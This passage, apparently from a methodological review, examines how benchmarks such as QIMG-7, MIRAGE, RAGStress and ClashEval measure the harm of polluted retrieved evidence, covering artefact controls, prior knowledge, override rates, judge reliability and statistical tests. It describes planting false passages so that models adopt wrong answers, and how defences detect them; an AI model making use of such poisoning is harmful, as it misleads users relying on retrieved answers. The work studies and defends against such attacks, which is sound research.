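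The classifier has to be simple, because a large language model might use facts from its training to reject a passage that puts Versailles in Lyon. It would then be detecting a falsehood rather than an artefact. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders reduces this risk for any classifier.

Punctuation is one likely difference. The instructions for both benchmarks forbid citations and brackets in the false passages, but nobody cleaned the web snippets in the same way. Snippets often contain cut-off sentences, ellipses and bracketed reference numbers. If these are common in the clean passages, a classifier could often tell clean passages from false ones by looking for them. It would probably also distinguish clean passages from fact-preserving rewrites easily. The most important test is therefore whether a classifier can distinguish false rewrites from fact-preserving ones, which it should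 not be able to do.

Researchers should repeat the check with only the titles and addresses to reveal missing fields. A third run with all the passages for a question together would reveal contradictions between them, which a classifier that reads one passage at a time can't detect.

Two published results suggest that polluted sets are easy to identify. With the thresholds that worked best, the *MIRAGE* defence accepted 99.9 percent of clean sets and 0.2 percent of polluted ones. In QIMG-7, Eletter and colleagues tested a defence called TextTrust, which uses GPT-4o mini to judge whether the text is trustworthy, given the question and the passages. It rejected the polluted text for all 110 questions. TextTrust isn't an artefact check, because GPT-4o mini is given the question and may recognise false claims from memory. But perfect detection is surprising for passages meant to be plausible,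 and it makes a proper artefact check more urgent.

An artefact doesn't necessarily affect the ordinary paired comparison. GPT-4o mini recognised every polluted set when asked to judge the evidence, but polluted text still cut its text-only score by more than half when it was asked to answer the question. It evidently made little use of the warning signs while answering. Artefacts are more likely to distort tests of defences, because defences are meant to find such signs.

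### Which controls do the benchmarks include?

The table covers the text evidence in the three benchmarks. "Not reported" means that no such control or measurement appears in the paper or its appendices.

| Possible difference | QIMG-7 | *MIRAGE* | RAGStress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | No fact-preserving rewrite | No fact-preserving rewrite | Off-topic additions serve as a partial control |
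| Agreement among passages | Independent rewrites only | Independent rewrites only | One document per question in each corruption condition |
| Source cues | Not reported | Not reported | Same wording about sources in both versions |
| Directness | Not reported | Rule against answering directly | Same template for both versions |
| Length | Not reported | Limits on how much text may change | Same template, but two corruption types add sentences |
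| Number of errors | At least two, with no counts | At least one, with no counts | One kind of change per document |
| Position | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relevance | Fixed passages and an automatic topic check | Fixed passages and an instruction to stay on topic | A retrieval measure, but no results from it |
| Artefact classifier | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

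RAGStress has the best controls of the three, although its documents look least like real web pages. It isn't entirely clear how its clean versions were written, because a figure caption attributes them to Claude 3 Haiku while an appendix describes an automatic conversion from a template. The discrepancy probably matters little, since all versions share the template. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for all the corruptions may have left a recognisable signature, which could affect the two Claude models they tested. They suggest repeating the work with a different generator.

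They also argue that the corruptions are "not inert artifacts" because the corruptions change the models' answers in the expected direction. This shows that these have an effect, but an artefact could change answers too. The small effect of the off-topic sentences is better evidence that falsehood is responsible.

Eletter and colleagues report a human check of QIMG-7's images but not of its polluted text, even though the text causes nearly all of the drop in performance. That drop is so large that authorship and length are unlikely to explain most of it, especially since paraphrasing had little effect in Ross and colleagues' results. Authorship and length could more easily explain smaller differences, such as those between datasets.

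Adding the missing authorship control would take only 550 fact-preserving rewrites, 110 new answers and 110 ratings, because text-only answers don't depend on the image. The answers would cost about two cents at the prices Eletter and colleagues give.

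## How do prior knowledge and flawed clean evidence distort the comparison?

Even if clean and polluted passages differ only in whether they are true, the drop in accuracy between them depends on what the model already knows and whether the clean passages answer the question. Researchers often assume that they do without checking.

### Two sources for one answer

A model can take an answer from its training or from its context, the material in its input. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call these parametric and contextual knowledge. If both give 1874 as the year the fictional Harrow Point Lighthouse opened, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers can tell only when the two sources disagree or one is missing.

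A model that can already answer a question correctly has less to gain from clean evidence. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions, each paired with a document that contains the answer. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o scored 8.8 percent without the document and 97.1 percent with it. On questions about Olympic records, its score rose less, from 62.8 to 92.1 percent.

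GPT-4o already answered many questions about Olympic records correctly but few about the news, so a false document could turn more right answers into wrong ones on the Olympic questions. On the news questions, accuracy would barely change even if the document led GPT-4o to state a falsehood instead of saying "I don't know", which may leave a user worse off.

A model with more prior knowledge isn't necessarily harmed more by polluted evidence, because models are less likely to abandon answers they gave with high confidence. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. In all six subject areas, models followed the document less often when this probability was higher. At its steepest, the trend was a drop of 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in probability.

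Models with similar knowledge can still differ widely in how often they follow a wrong document. GPT-4o and Claude Opus scored almost the same without documents (46.7 and 46.3 percent) and with correct ones (94.1 and 93.9 percent). But when the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent.

### From swapped names to graded errors

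Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by entity substitution, which replaces the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In one example, they took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

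memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

They wanted models to follow updated documents, so they treated a high ratio as a fault. In a pollution test, a high ratio counts as a sign of robustness.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither version, and these can be common even when the passage is still true. In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15 percent of the new answers matched neither name. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40 percent were forms of the original answer that the strict scoring had missed, but the harmless edit still replaced a fair number of right answers with wrong ones. Substitution can also damage a passage's grammar, which *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) lists as another possible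 cause of lower performance.

In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues multiplied some numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names in ways that ranged from slight to absurd. Models generally followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

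More recent work shows how much the test's set-up affects the results. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. In that second set-up, the false sentence also had less effect on answers about well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6 percent of the most obscure subjects but 53.8 percent of the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

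This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models keep their trained answers or adopt those in the context. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes work in which models kept their trained answers when the context held evidence both for and against them. Models are much more likely to adopt a false answer when the context is a single fluent false passage that nothing contradicts. QIMG-7's fully polluted text is closer to the single false passage, since the model receives no intact true text and gives no answer beforehand.

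Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. For Qwen3-14B, rewording the question as an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often the model gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80.

They also tested what each model could recall without conflicting evidence. Several of the older, smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test. When such a model repeats a false author from its input, the error shows ignorance rather than deference, because the model didn't know the correct answer to begin with. This is a good reason to collect each model's answer without evidence before calling an error an override.

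### Yigit-Sert's test of known answers

Yigit-Sert based her study on this check. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B first answered 100 TruthfulQA questions from their own knowledge. By her count, GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama got 49. She then tested each model on the questions it had answered correctly, using the clean, mixed and false sets of passages. The override rate is the share of these questions that the model now got wrong. She published the rates as decimals, and the counts below are reconstructed from them.

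| Passages | GPT-4o, of 74 questions | Llama 3.1 8B, of 48 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 28 (37.8%) | 20 (41.7%) |
| Two clean, one false | 31 (41.9%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| One clean, two false | 34 (45.9%) | 28 (58.3%) |
| Three false | 42 (56.8%) | 27 (56.3%) |

The Llama column uses 48 questions because all four printed rates fit that total. The 41.7 percent rate is impossible with 49 questions, since 20 errors would be 40.8 percent and 21 would be 42.9 percent. One question may have dropped out between the first test and the second, which would make little difference to the results.

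GPT-4o abandoned more than half of its right answers when given false passages (bottom row), but it also lost many of them when given passages that were supposed to be clean (top row). Only the difference of 19 percentage points can count as the effect of replacing clean passages with false ones. For Llama, the difference is 56.3 − 41.7 = 14.6 points.

The net changes are small, 14 questions for GPT-4o and 7 for Llama. Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama when two of the three passages are false, but the count rises by only five questions at that step, then falls by one when no clean passage is left. The general upward trend is more believable than the shape of the curve.

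Her confidence ratings are a clue to what went wrong with the clean passages. She rated each wrong answer 0 if hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. The average rating of GPT-4o's wrong answers was 1.607 higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since ratings run from 0 to 2, the average was at most 0.393 with clean passages and at least 1.607 with false ones. This means at least 60% of the wrong answers with clean passages were hedged, and at least 60% of those with false passages were assertive.

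So "override" is a misleading name for much of the 37.8 percent. Yigit-Sert marked an answer incorrect if it didn't state the right fact, which would include an answer saying that the passages don't settle the question. Most of the errors on clean evidence seem to be roughly of this kind, whereas the false passages led GPT-4o to state falsehoods. Because the 19-point excess counts both kinds of error equally, it probably understates the rise in confident false answers.

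The instructions also differed. For the first answer, the model was told to use only its own knowledge. For the later ones, it was told to use the retrieved passages and to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. A model could change a right answer to a wrong one partly because it was following the later instructions. Jeripity Venkata found that models nearly always followed a false sentence when told to rely only on the document, but did so between 6 and 71 percent of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

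### Why clean evidence has to be verified

Yigit-Sert searched for clean passages using the question combined with its correct answer, which a real search system wouldn't have. She took the three Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest and cut each to its first three or four sentences. But a paragraph can rank highly without supporting the answer, and the cut can remove the sentence that supports it. She acknowledges that the passages may be noisy or incomplete because she selected them automatically.

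GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent in *ClashEval* when given the correct document, although it had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without it. With Yigit-Sert's clean passages, it scored only 62.2 percent on questions it had already answered correctly. The two studies used different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Wu and colleagues wrote each *ClashEval* question from its document, so the document almost certainly contains the answer. That seems the most likely reason for the gap.

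Passages that don't contain the answer can still affect whether a model gives the answer it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models given context disregarded a trained answer in over 60 percent of cases, even if the context was irrelevant. Fouilhé and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Putting about 100 words on plant-cell biology between a false statement and the question raised the rate at which one older model, Pythia 2.8B, followed the false statement from 29 to 93 percent. In some newer models, the same text strengthened the memorised answer.

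Some of QIMG-7's clean text has the same problem. Eletter and colleagues report two cases in which unaltered passages were a poor guide to the answer.

The first is the William Post biography, for which most of the passages were off the subject. An unrelated passage is still unrelated after it is rewritten to be false, so clean and polluted text should give nearly the same results on such a question, however the model handles false evidence. The answer from memory described a lottery winner and contained errors that the judge missed.

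The second is the Bartimaeus question, which asks for the titles of the novels and came with passages that gave conflicting information about them. GPT-4o mini's multimodal answer listed the right titles but described them as "four main books", and the judge scored it 0. Its answer from memory, three main novels and a prequel, scored 1. The image was polluted, but the edit only turned the paperbacks into glowing tablets, which has no bearing on which book is the prequel. The conflicting text is a more likely source of the error.

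These two cases don't show how common the problem is, but the dataset averages give a rough indication. Text-only answers with clean passages average 0.998 on LongFact and 0.991 on AlpacaFact, but 0.859 on Biography and 0.831 on FAVA, which contain the William Post and Bartimaeus questions. Each dataset has 20 questions, so the shortfall equals about three questions scoring zero in each of the last two. Some of it may come from model errors. The scores are also not fully reliable where the passages are flawed, because the judge uses the same passages as its reference.

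Flawed clean passages usually make pollution look less harmful than it is. They lower the clean score, and pollution can't lower the score further on questions the model already gets wrong. In Yigit-Sert's study, GPT-4o answered 46 questions correctly with clean passages. The false passages must have made at least 14 of those answers wrong, or 30 percent, and the true figure could be much higher if they also led the model to correct some of its 28 wrong answers. For Llama, the minimum is 7 of 28 correct answers, or 25 percent. Question-by-question results would give the exact figures.

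Researchers can avoid most of this by reading the clean passages before testing any model. For each question, a reader would check four things:

- The passages are about the right subject.
- At least one of them supports the reference answer.
- None of them contradicts it or another passage.
- The reference answer agrees with a source outside the set.

For Yigit-Sert's study, that means reading 300 short extracts, perhaps a few days' work for one person. Readers should not see the models' answers first, because they might declare a passage flawed whenever a model got the question wrong. There is also a case for keeping the flawed questions and reporting them separately, since real searches return irrelevant and conflicting pages, and it is useful to know how a system performs with ordinary search results. That performance, however, does not measure how much harm falsehoods do.

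### The cost of keeping only known questions

Restricting the test to questions that a model answered correctly on its own is useful because every later error is then a loss of a correct answer, but it also creates new problems.

Lucky guesses can distort the comparison, because a model may guess correctly once and wrongly the next time with no change in the evidence. Suppose a model reliably knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 35 percent chance of getting each of the other 40 right. On average, it will answer 74 correctly, 14 of them by luck. If researchers keep those 74 questions and ask them again, the model will get about 9 wrong, which gives an override rate of 12 percent even though it saw no passages.

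Luck of this kind should affect clean and polluted evidence about equally, so subtracting one rate from the other removes much of it. It therefore inflates the 19-point excess less than the 37.8 and 56.8 percent rates. Yigit-Sert also set the models to vary their wording very little, which makes random changes less likely. But an answer that is stable under one prompt can still change under another, as the results with "Of course" show. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) discusses the possibility that such instability comes from contradictory versions of a fact in the training data.

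The remedy is to ask each question several times, in several wordings, before deciding that a model knows the answer. A researcher might require nine correct answers out of ten. Collecting one more no-evidence answer to each question after the selection would also help as a check. If the model answers 5 of the 74 selected questions wrong without any passages, about 7 percentage points of any override rate have nothing to do with retrieval. Yigit-Sert doesn't report such a check.

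The filter also leaves each model with a different set of questions. GPT-4o's 74 questions and Llama's 49 could have as few as 23 in common. Llama's set probably has a larger share of easy, widely known facts, which models tend to keep answering correctly despite polluted evidence. GPT-4o's set includes harder questions, on which its answers may be easier to change. The excess of 19 points for GPT-4o and 14.6 for Llama therefore doesn't show which model is more easily misled.

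To compare models, researchers should use the questions that every model answered correctly. This set shrinks as they add models, and it contains a disproportionate share of easy questions, so they need to start with a large pool. With only 100 questions and two models, the set might be too small to show anything but a very large difference.

The filter also favors models that ignore evidence. A system that discarded every retrieved passage would have an override rate of zero, apart from luck, and would look perfectly robust, but it would be useless for any question it couldn't already answer. Wu and colleagues designed *ClashEval* to prevent this by including cases where the model is wrong and the document is right. Claude Opus resisted false documents much better than GPT-4o did, but it wasn't ignoring documents in general, because it followed correct ones about as often when its own answer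 was wrong (90.1 percent, against 90.3 for GPT-4o).

For the same reason, researchers should publish results for all questions alongside the filtered results. Yigit-Sert partly does this, with a curve showing that both models' accuracy on all 100 questions declines as the share of false passages grows. The unfiltered results show how a system's overall accuracy changes, and the filtered results show how much of the loss comes from questions it could already answer.

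A more drastic solution is to ask about things that no model can have learned, such as the invented companies and shipment records in *DRNOISE*. Apart from lucky guesses, every correct answer must then come from the evidence, and no model starts with an advantage. Questions about very recent news work similarly for a while. GPT-4o scored only 8.8 percent on the *ClashEval* news questions, which shows how little it knew about events from March 2024, but models trained later may well have read about them.

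Invented records also remove the conflict between a model's prior knowledge and the evidence, so they can't show how often polluted evidence changes an answer the model would otherwise get right. Measuring that requires real facts, a reliable record of which ones each model could produce without the evidence, and clean passages that someone has checked for errors.

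## How should answers be scored and differences tested?

Researchers have to grade each answer and then test whether scores with clean and polluted evidence differ by more than chance would produce. A poor choice of method at either step can hide a real effect of pollution or produce a false one.

### The support score

The judging model in QIMG-7 gives every answer one of four labels. Eletter and colleagues convert the labels to numbers, with 1 for supported, 0.5 for partially supported, 0.25 for uncertain and 0 for unsupported. The support score is the average of these numbers.

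This scale works against the prompt, which tells the model to say it is uncertain if the evidence is unreliable or conflicting. Suppose a model receives five false passages that give different opening years for the fictional Harrow Point Lighthouse. If it replies that its sources disagree and that it can't give a date, it follows the prompt but scores 0.25. If it ignores the disagreement and mixes a few false claims with a few true ones, it can score 0.5.

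The scale also rewards guessing. A right answer scores 1, admitting uncertainty scores 0.25, and a wrong answer scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score than admitting uncertainty whenever the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. That may be reasonable for trivia, but someone looking up the dose of a drug would want the model to be much surer before it answered.

A cautious answer can score below 0.25. In one published example, the question is about the Global Review of Ernst & Young, an accounting firm. One of the defences that Eletter and colleagues tested set the evidence aside and answered that it could not provide information about the review from the available evidence. The judge scored this 0, the same as a fabrication. If the defence returned the no-evidence answer, as it apparently did, the example supports the earlier suspicion that the shared prompt makes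 a model hedge when it has no evidence.

Averaging the labels also hides differences that matter to users. The three invented systems below each answer 100 questions and score 0.49 on average, the same average as GPT-4o mini's multimodal answers with polluted text.

| System | Supported | Partially supported | Uncertain | Unsupported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0.49 |
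| B | 32 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.49 |

System A gives an unsupported answer to half of the questions, and system B never does. Nearly every answer from system C mixes supported and unsupported claims. The paper on QIMG-7 reports only averages, but the released files include the judge's outputs, so anyone could count the labels.

### Four outcomes instead of one score

A more informative report would count four outcomes separately under each condition:

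- Correct answers.
- False-answer adoption, where the model gives the planted false answer.
- Abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says that the evidence doesn't settle the question.
- Other errors, including mistakes from the model's own memory.

*DRNOISE* already makes part of this separation by counting only the planted answer as deference. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to RAGStress, uses a similar measure. It changes one statement in a passage so that the passage supports a chosen wrong answer, then measures how often a model gives that answer to questions it had answered correctly without evidence. An answer that mentions both the right and the wrong option doesn't count as adoption.

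The prompt affects how to interpret such a count, because a model told to trust the documents is following instructions when it gives the planted answer. On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer about 20 percent of the time when the prompt told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they appeared mistaken. The rate was 8 to 9 percent when the prompt told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

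Automatic scoring can easily miss abstentions. Zhou and colleagues' program compares each answer with the right answer and the planted one, then labels it "right", "planted" or "neither". People who checked 150 outputs from each category agreed with the program on 94.2 percent of the 450. But the 150 "neither" outputs included 71 hedged answers and 64 other errors, along with 9 right answers and 6 planted ones that the program had failed to recognise. Counting the whole category as errors would therefore combine the hedged answers with a similar number of wrong ones.

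Pairing makes the four counts more useful because researchers can see what replaced each correct answer. The invented results below cover 100 questions, each with one planted false answer.

| Result with clean evidence | Correct with polluted evidence | Planted answer | Abstained | Other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Not correct | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 15 |

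Accuracy falls from 85 to 33 percent. The model loses 55 of its correct answers, replacing 35 with the planted falsehood and 15 with an abstention. A defence that turned those 35 falsehoods into abstentions would leave accuracy unchanged but make the system much safer.

Researchers should also count how often the model gives the planted answer with clean evidence, because some planted answers are common mistakes that a model might make without having read anything false. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption rate doesn't by itself show the causal effect of the edit. Subtracting the clean rate from the polluted rate would give a better estimate of that effect.

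When answers run to several sentences, as in QIMG-7, there is no single planted answer, but researchers could still measure adoption. An annotator could list the altered facts from GPT-4o mini's notes on the false passages and mark which ones each answer repeats. For example, the answer about Versailles would count as repeating both the move to Lyon and the military headquarters.

### What should the judge compare answers with?

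QIMG-7's judge may mark down true facts that the clean passages don't mention, such as the height of a lighthouse when the passages give only its opening date. This puts answers written without evidence at a disadvantage compared with answers written from those passages.

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter and colleagues largely avoid this problem with VeriScore, a scoring method that breaks each answer into factual claims and searches Google for each one. A verifying model then reads the search results and labels the claim supported, unsupported or insufficient. The verifier doesn't see the passages that the answering model read, and the procedure is the same for clean and polluted evidence.

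VeriScore combines accuracy with completeness. If an answer makes N claims, S of them are supported, and K is the median number of claims per answer in the dataset, then:

precision = S / N

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 12. An answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with eight supported claims and four false ones scores 0.67. An answer that only expresses uncertainty has no supported claims and scores 0, so VeriScore penalises caution even more than the support score does.

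Comparing the two benchmarks gives some idea of whether QIMG-7's reference puts answers given without evidence at a disadvantage. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores out of 100, without evidence and with clean text alone.

| Dataset | QIMG-7, no evidence | QIMG-7, clean text | Gain | *MIRAGE*, no evidence | *MIRAGE*, clean text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 95.9 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 2.9 |
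| Biography | 63.4 | 85.9 | 22.5 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 25.5 |
| AlpacaFact | 86.7 | 99.1 | 12.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 3.2 |
| FAVA | 60.5 | 83.1 | 22.6 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 6.2 |

The gains from clean text are similar on LongFact and Biography, but on AlpacaFact and FAVA they are almost four times as large in QIMG-7. One would expect this if QIMG-7's judge penalised true claims that the clean passages don't mention. This matters most for FAVA, where the QIMG-7 scores suggest that most of the drop from pollution is lost benefit rather than harm. If the no-evidence score is too low, more of that drop is harm.

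The comparison is only suggestive because QIMG-7 uses 20 questions from each of these two datasets, gives the model five passages instead of twenty, and scores on a different scale. Running VeriScore on QIMG-7's stored no-evidence answers would be a direct test.

VeriScore's evidence isn't fully independent either. It searches Google, which also supplied the clean passages, so it may retrieve the same page that the model read, including any errors on it. The checks on VeriScore's labels are encouraging but limited. Two annotators checked 150 claims and reached 87.3 percent agreement, but it is unclear from the paper whether this means agreement with each other or with VeriScore. Four language models labelled 600 claims, and their labels matched VeriScore's 92.3 percent of the time on average.

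### How reliable is the judge?

In QIMG-7's main experiments, GPT-4o mini writes the answers, chooses between them in the defences that require a choice, and judges the results. If the model has learned a false claim, it could therefore repeat that claim in an answer and miss the error when judging.

This may be why the judge missed errors in the no-evidence answer about William Post. Eletter and colleagues report that the answer had the wrong birth date, yet the judge gave it full marks. The clean passages were mostly off topic, so GPT-4o mini probably accepted the biography because it matched what the model had learned in training.

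Eletter and colleagues had six more models score 512 of the outputs to see how much the choice of judge matters. The table gives the average score of the multimodal answers across clean and polluted text.

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.680 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.568 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.559 |
| o3-mini | 0.492 |
| GPT-4o | 0.484 |
| o3 | 0.438 |
| o4-mini | 0.430 |

Of the seven judges, GPT-4o mini gives the highest scores, by more than 0.1. It may be lenient in general, or it may favour its own writing. Having all seven judges score answers from several models would help separate these explanations. The judges are also all OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

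The main weakness of this check for a paired test is that it doesn't report clean and polluted scores separately. An average of 0.43 could come from 0.65 with clean text and 0.21 with polluted text, or from 0.50 and 0.36. The ranking of the methods hardly changes from judge to judge, but the paper doesn't show whether the size of the drop caused by pollution changes with the judge.

One member of the QIMG-7 team provided that comparison by labelling 96 outputs by hand, from 32 cases with three methods each. The labels matched the judge's on 78 outputs (81.2 percent), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.641. The human scores for multimodal answers average 0.922 for the 16 cases with clean text and 0.406 for the 16 with polluted text. This drop of 0.516 is larger than the 0.418 drop in the automatic judge's scores on the full benchmark, so the main finding doesn't seem to come from a quirk of the judge.

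The 96 labels provide less evidence than 96 independent labels would. The other two methods choose from answers that the model has already written, so the annotator may have read the same text two or three times. The annotator also used the same clean evidence as the judge, so this check can't reveal problems with the reference.

For 25 of the questions, Eletter and colleagues also split the answers into claims and had a model judge each one against the clean evidence. The average for multimodal answers fell from 0.894 with clean text to 0.504 with polluted text, which is close to the main result. Scoring each claim makes a single wrong date easier to detect, but averaging the claim scores can make the error seem unimportant. If the question is when a lighthouse opened, an answer with the wrong year and nine true details still scores 0.9.

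### Counting questions, not rows

Rows for the same question tend to get similar scores, so treating QIMG-7's 1,760 rows per method as independent will make the findings look far too certain. If the model repeats the Lyon story about Versailles once, it will probably repeat it in most of the other polluted-text rows for that question.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each question has m rows and the scores of two rows from the same question have correlation ρ, then

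effective number of rows = total rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With polluted text, there are 880 rows and m is 8. If ρ is 0.8, the effective sample size is 880 / 6.6, or about 133. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average is about 0.035. Treating all 880 rows as independent would give 0.013.

Eletter and colleagues deal with this by using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. Their version draws whole questions:

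1. From each dataset, draw as many questions as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, take all 16 rows and the scores of every method.
3. Recalculate the averages as before, first within each question, then within each dataset, then across the four datasets.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.

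Because a question's rows always stay together, having more image versions doesn't make the result look more certain than 110 questions can justify.

The paper gives intervals for comparisons between methods but not for the drop of 0.418. The closest comparison is between the multimodal answers and a defence, both on polluted text. The defence falls back on the no-evidence answer in 98.9 percent of those rows, so the difference of 0.261 closely approximates how far polluted evidence lowers performance below the no-evidence level. Its interval, from 0.211 to 0.315, is far from zero, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain that harm. An interval of similar width around 0.418 would also be far from zero.

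These intervals assume that the questions are a random sample, but Eletter and colleagues took the first questions in each dataset. The intervals also treat the stored answers and scores as fixed, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models wrote and judged the answers again.

Zhou and colleagues also resample whole questions, and their results show why intervals are useful. On each of their three main datasets, the 15 systems on average gave the planted answer most often when it appeared at the end of the edited passage, less often at the beginning and least often in the middle. In a separate test with 300 questions per model and intervals for every comparison, models gave the planted answer about 10 percentage points more often when it was at the end than in the middle if the prompt told them to trust the documents. Every interval for the difference between the beginning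 and the middle included zero, so only part of the ranking has firm support.

Testing many differences can produce false positives. Seven kinds of image pollution on four datasets give 28 comparisons, and one or two of their 95 percent intervals should exclude zero even if the pollution has no effect. Researchers should choose their main comparison before looking at the results, or use wider intervals.

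### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, as in the multiple-choice questions that Yang and colleagues use, researchers can apply McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions whose result changes between the two conditions. It compares the number that go from right with clean evidence to wrong with polluted evidence with the number that go from wrong to right. If pollution had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

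In the invented table of 100 questions above, b is 55 and c is 3. The chance of such an uneven split in 58 coin tosses is far below one in a billion. With more than about 25 changes, a common approximation is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. Here, the result is 46.6.

The test requires the results for each question, which papers often leave out. In Yigit-Sert's study, GPT-4o answered 46 of 74 questions correctly with clean passages and 32 with false ones. The published percentages are compatible with 14 answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. They are also compatible with 42 changing from right to wrong and 28 from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of about 0.12.

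McNemar's test also needs exactly one pair of answers per question. Yang and colleagues test 700 questions with each type of corruption at three levels of severity. Pooling the levels would count every question three times, so researchers should test each level separately or use the bootstrap. The bootstrap is also the better choice for the support score, which has four possible values instead of two.

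### A comparison that should show no effect

QIMG-7's no-evidence answers serve as a negative control because polluted text cannot affect them. The differences vary in sign and size across datasets.

| Dataset | Clean-text rows | Polluted-text rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFact | 0.855 | 0.880 | −0.025 |
| Biography | 0.628 | 0.641 | −0.013 |
| LongFact | 0.966 | 0.951 | +0.015 |
| FAVA | 0.622 | 0.588 | +0.034 |

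These differences come from random variation in how the model writes its answers and how the judge scores them. Among the four methods that Eletter and colleagues compare, the largest average effect of polluting the image is 0.026, which is no larger than the differences that appear in single datasets when nothing has changed.

The control also gives a rough estimate of the noise. The four differences are about as large as we would expect if scores for the same question varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.2. If multimodal answers vary as much, scores for two kinds of image would typically differ by about 0.03 even if neither kind had any effect. The main comparison between clean and polluted text averages over eight rows per question, which reduces this noise to about 0.01.

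Answers written from polluted text may be less stable than that. In the early development test on LongFact, the text-only averages with polluted text differed by 0.11 between image conditions, even though those conditions could not affect them. The no-evidence averages differed by only 0.03 between the same conditions.

Researchers can use a negative control to detect mistakes as well as noise. If the scores for no-evidence answers differed by 0.2 between clean and polluted text, researchers would have reason to suspect that evidence had leaked into the prompt, a script had mixed up rows, or the model had changed between runs.

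### What repeated answers would add

Asking the same question several times under the same conditions shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the model and how much from the choice of questions. Let s be the standard deviation of the true drop across questions, g the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same question, n the number of questions and r the number of answers per condition. The standard error of the average drop is then

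√[(s² + 2g²/r) / n]

Suppose s is 0.3, g is 0.2 and n is 110. The standard error is 0.039 with one answer per condition and 0.031 with five. Even unlimited repeats couldn't reduce it below 0.029. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer per condition, would reduce it to 0.028, so adding new questions, if they are available, usually helps more than repeating existing ones.

Some published tests include repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues ran six systems five times each, and the standard deviation of the adoption rate between runs was at most 1.6 percentage points. The *DRNOISE* results come from three runs, and GPT-5.4's clean accuracy of 81.7 percent has a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. That standard deviation covers only variation on the same 100 tasks. Using a different 100 tasks would typically move the result by about 4 points.

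Repeats also show how planted answers are spread across questions, which a single answer per question can't. A model that gives the planted answer 30 percent of the time might always give it on three questions out of ten, or give it three times out of ten on every question. In the first case, researchers could look for what those three questions have in common. In the second, asking the model several times and taking its most frequent answer might remove much of the problem.

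In QIMG-7, repeats would help most with the image comparisons, because each question has only one multimodal answer for each combination of text and image. At the prices that Eletter and colleagues report, generating all 1,760 multimodal answers again would cost about a dollar, not counting the judge. Having the judge score some of the same answers twice would show how much of the noise comes from judging rather than from writing the answers.

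## Can a paired test show that a defence works?

A defence against retrieval pollution should keep most of the improvement that retrieval brings when the evidence is clean. It should also stop polluted evidence from making answers worse than they would be without retrieval. A paired test can measure whether it does both.

### Two trivial policies

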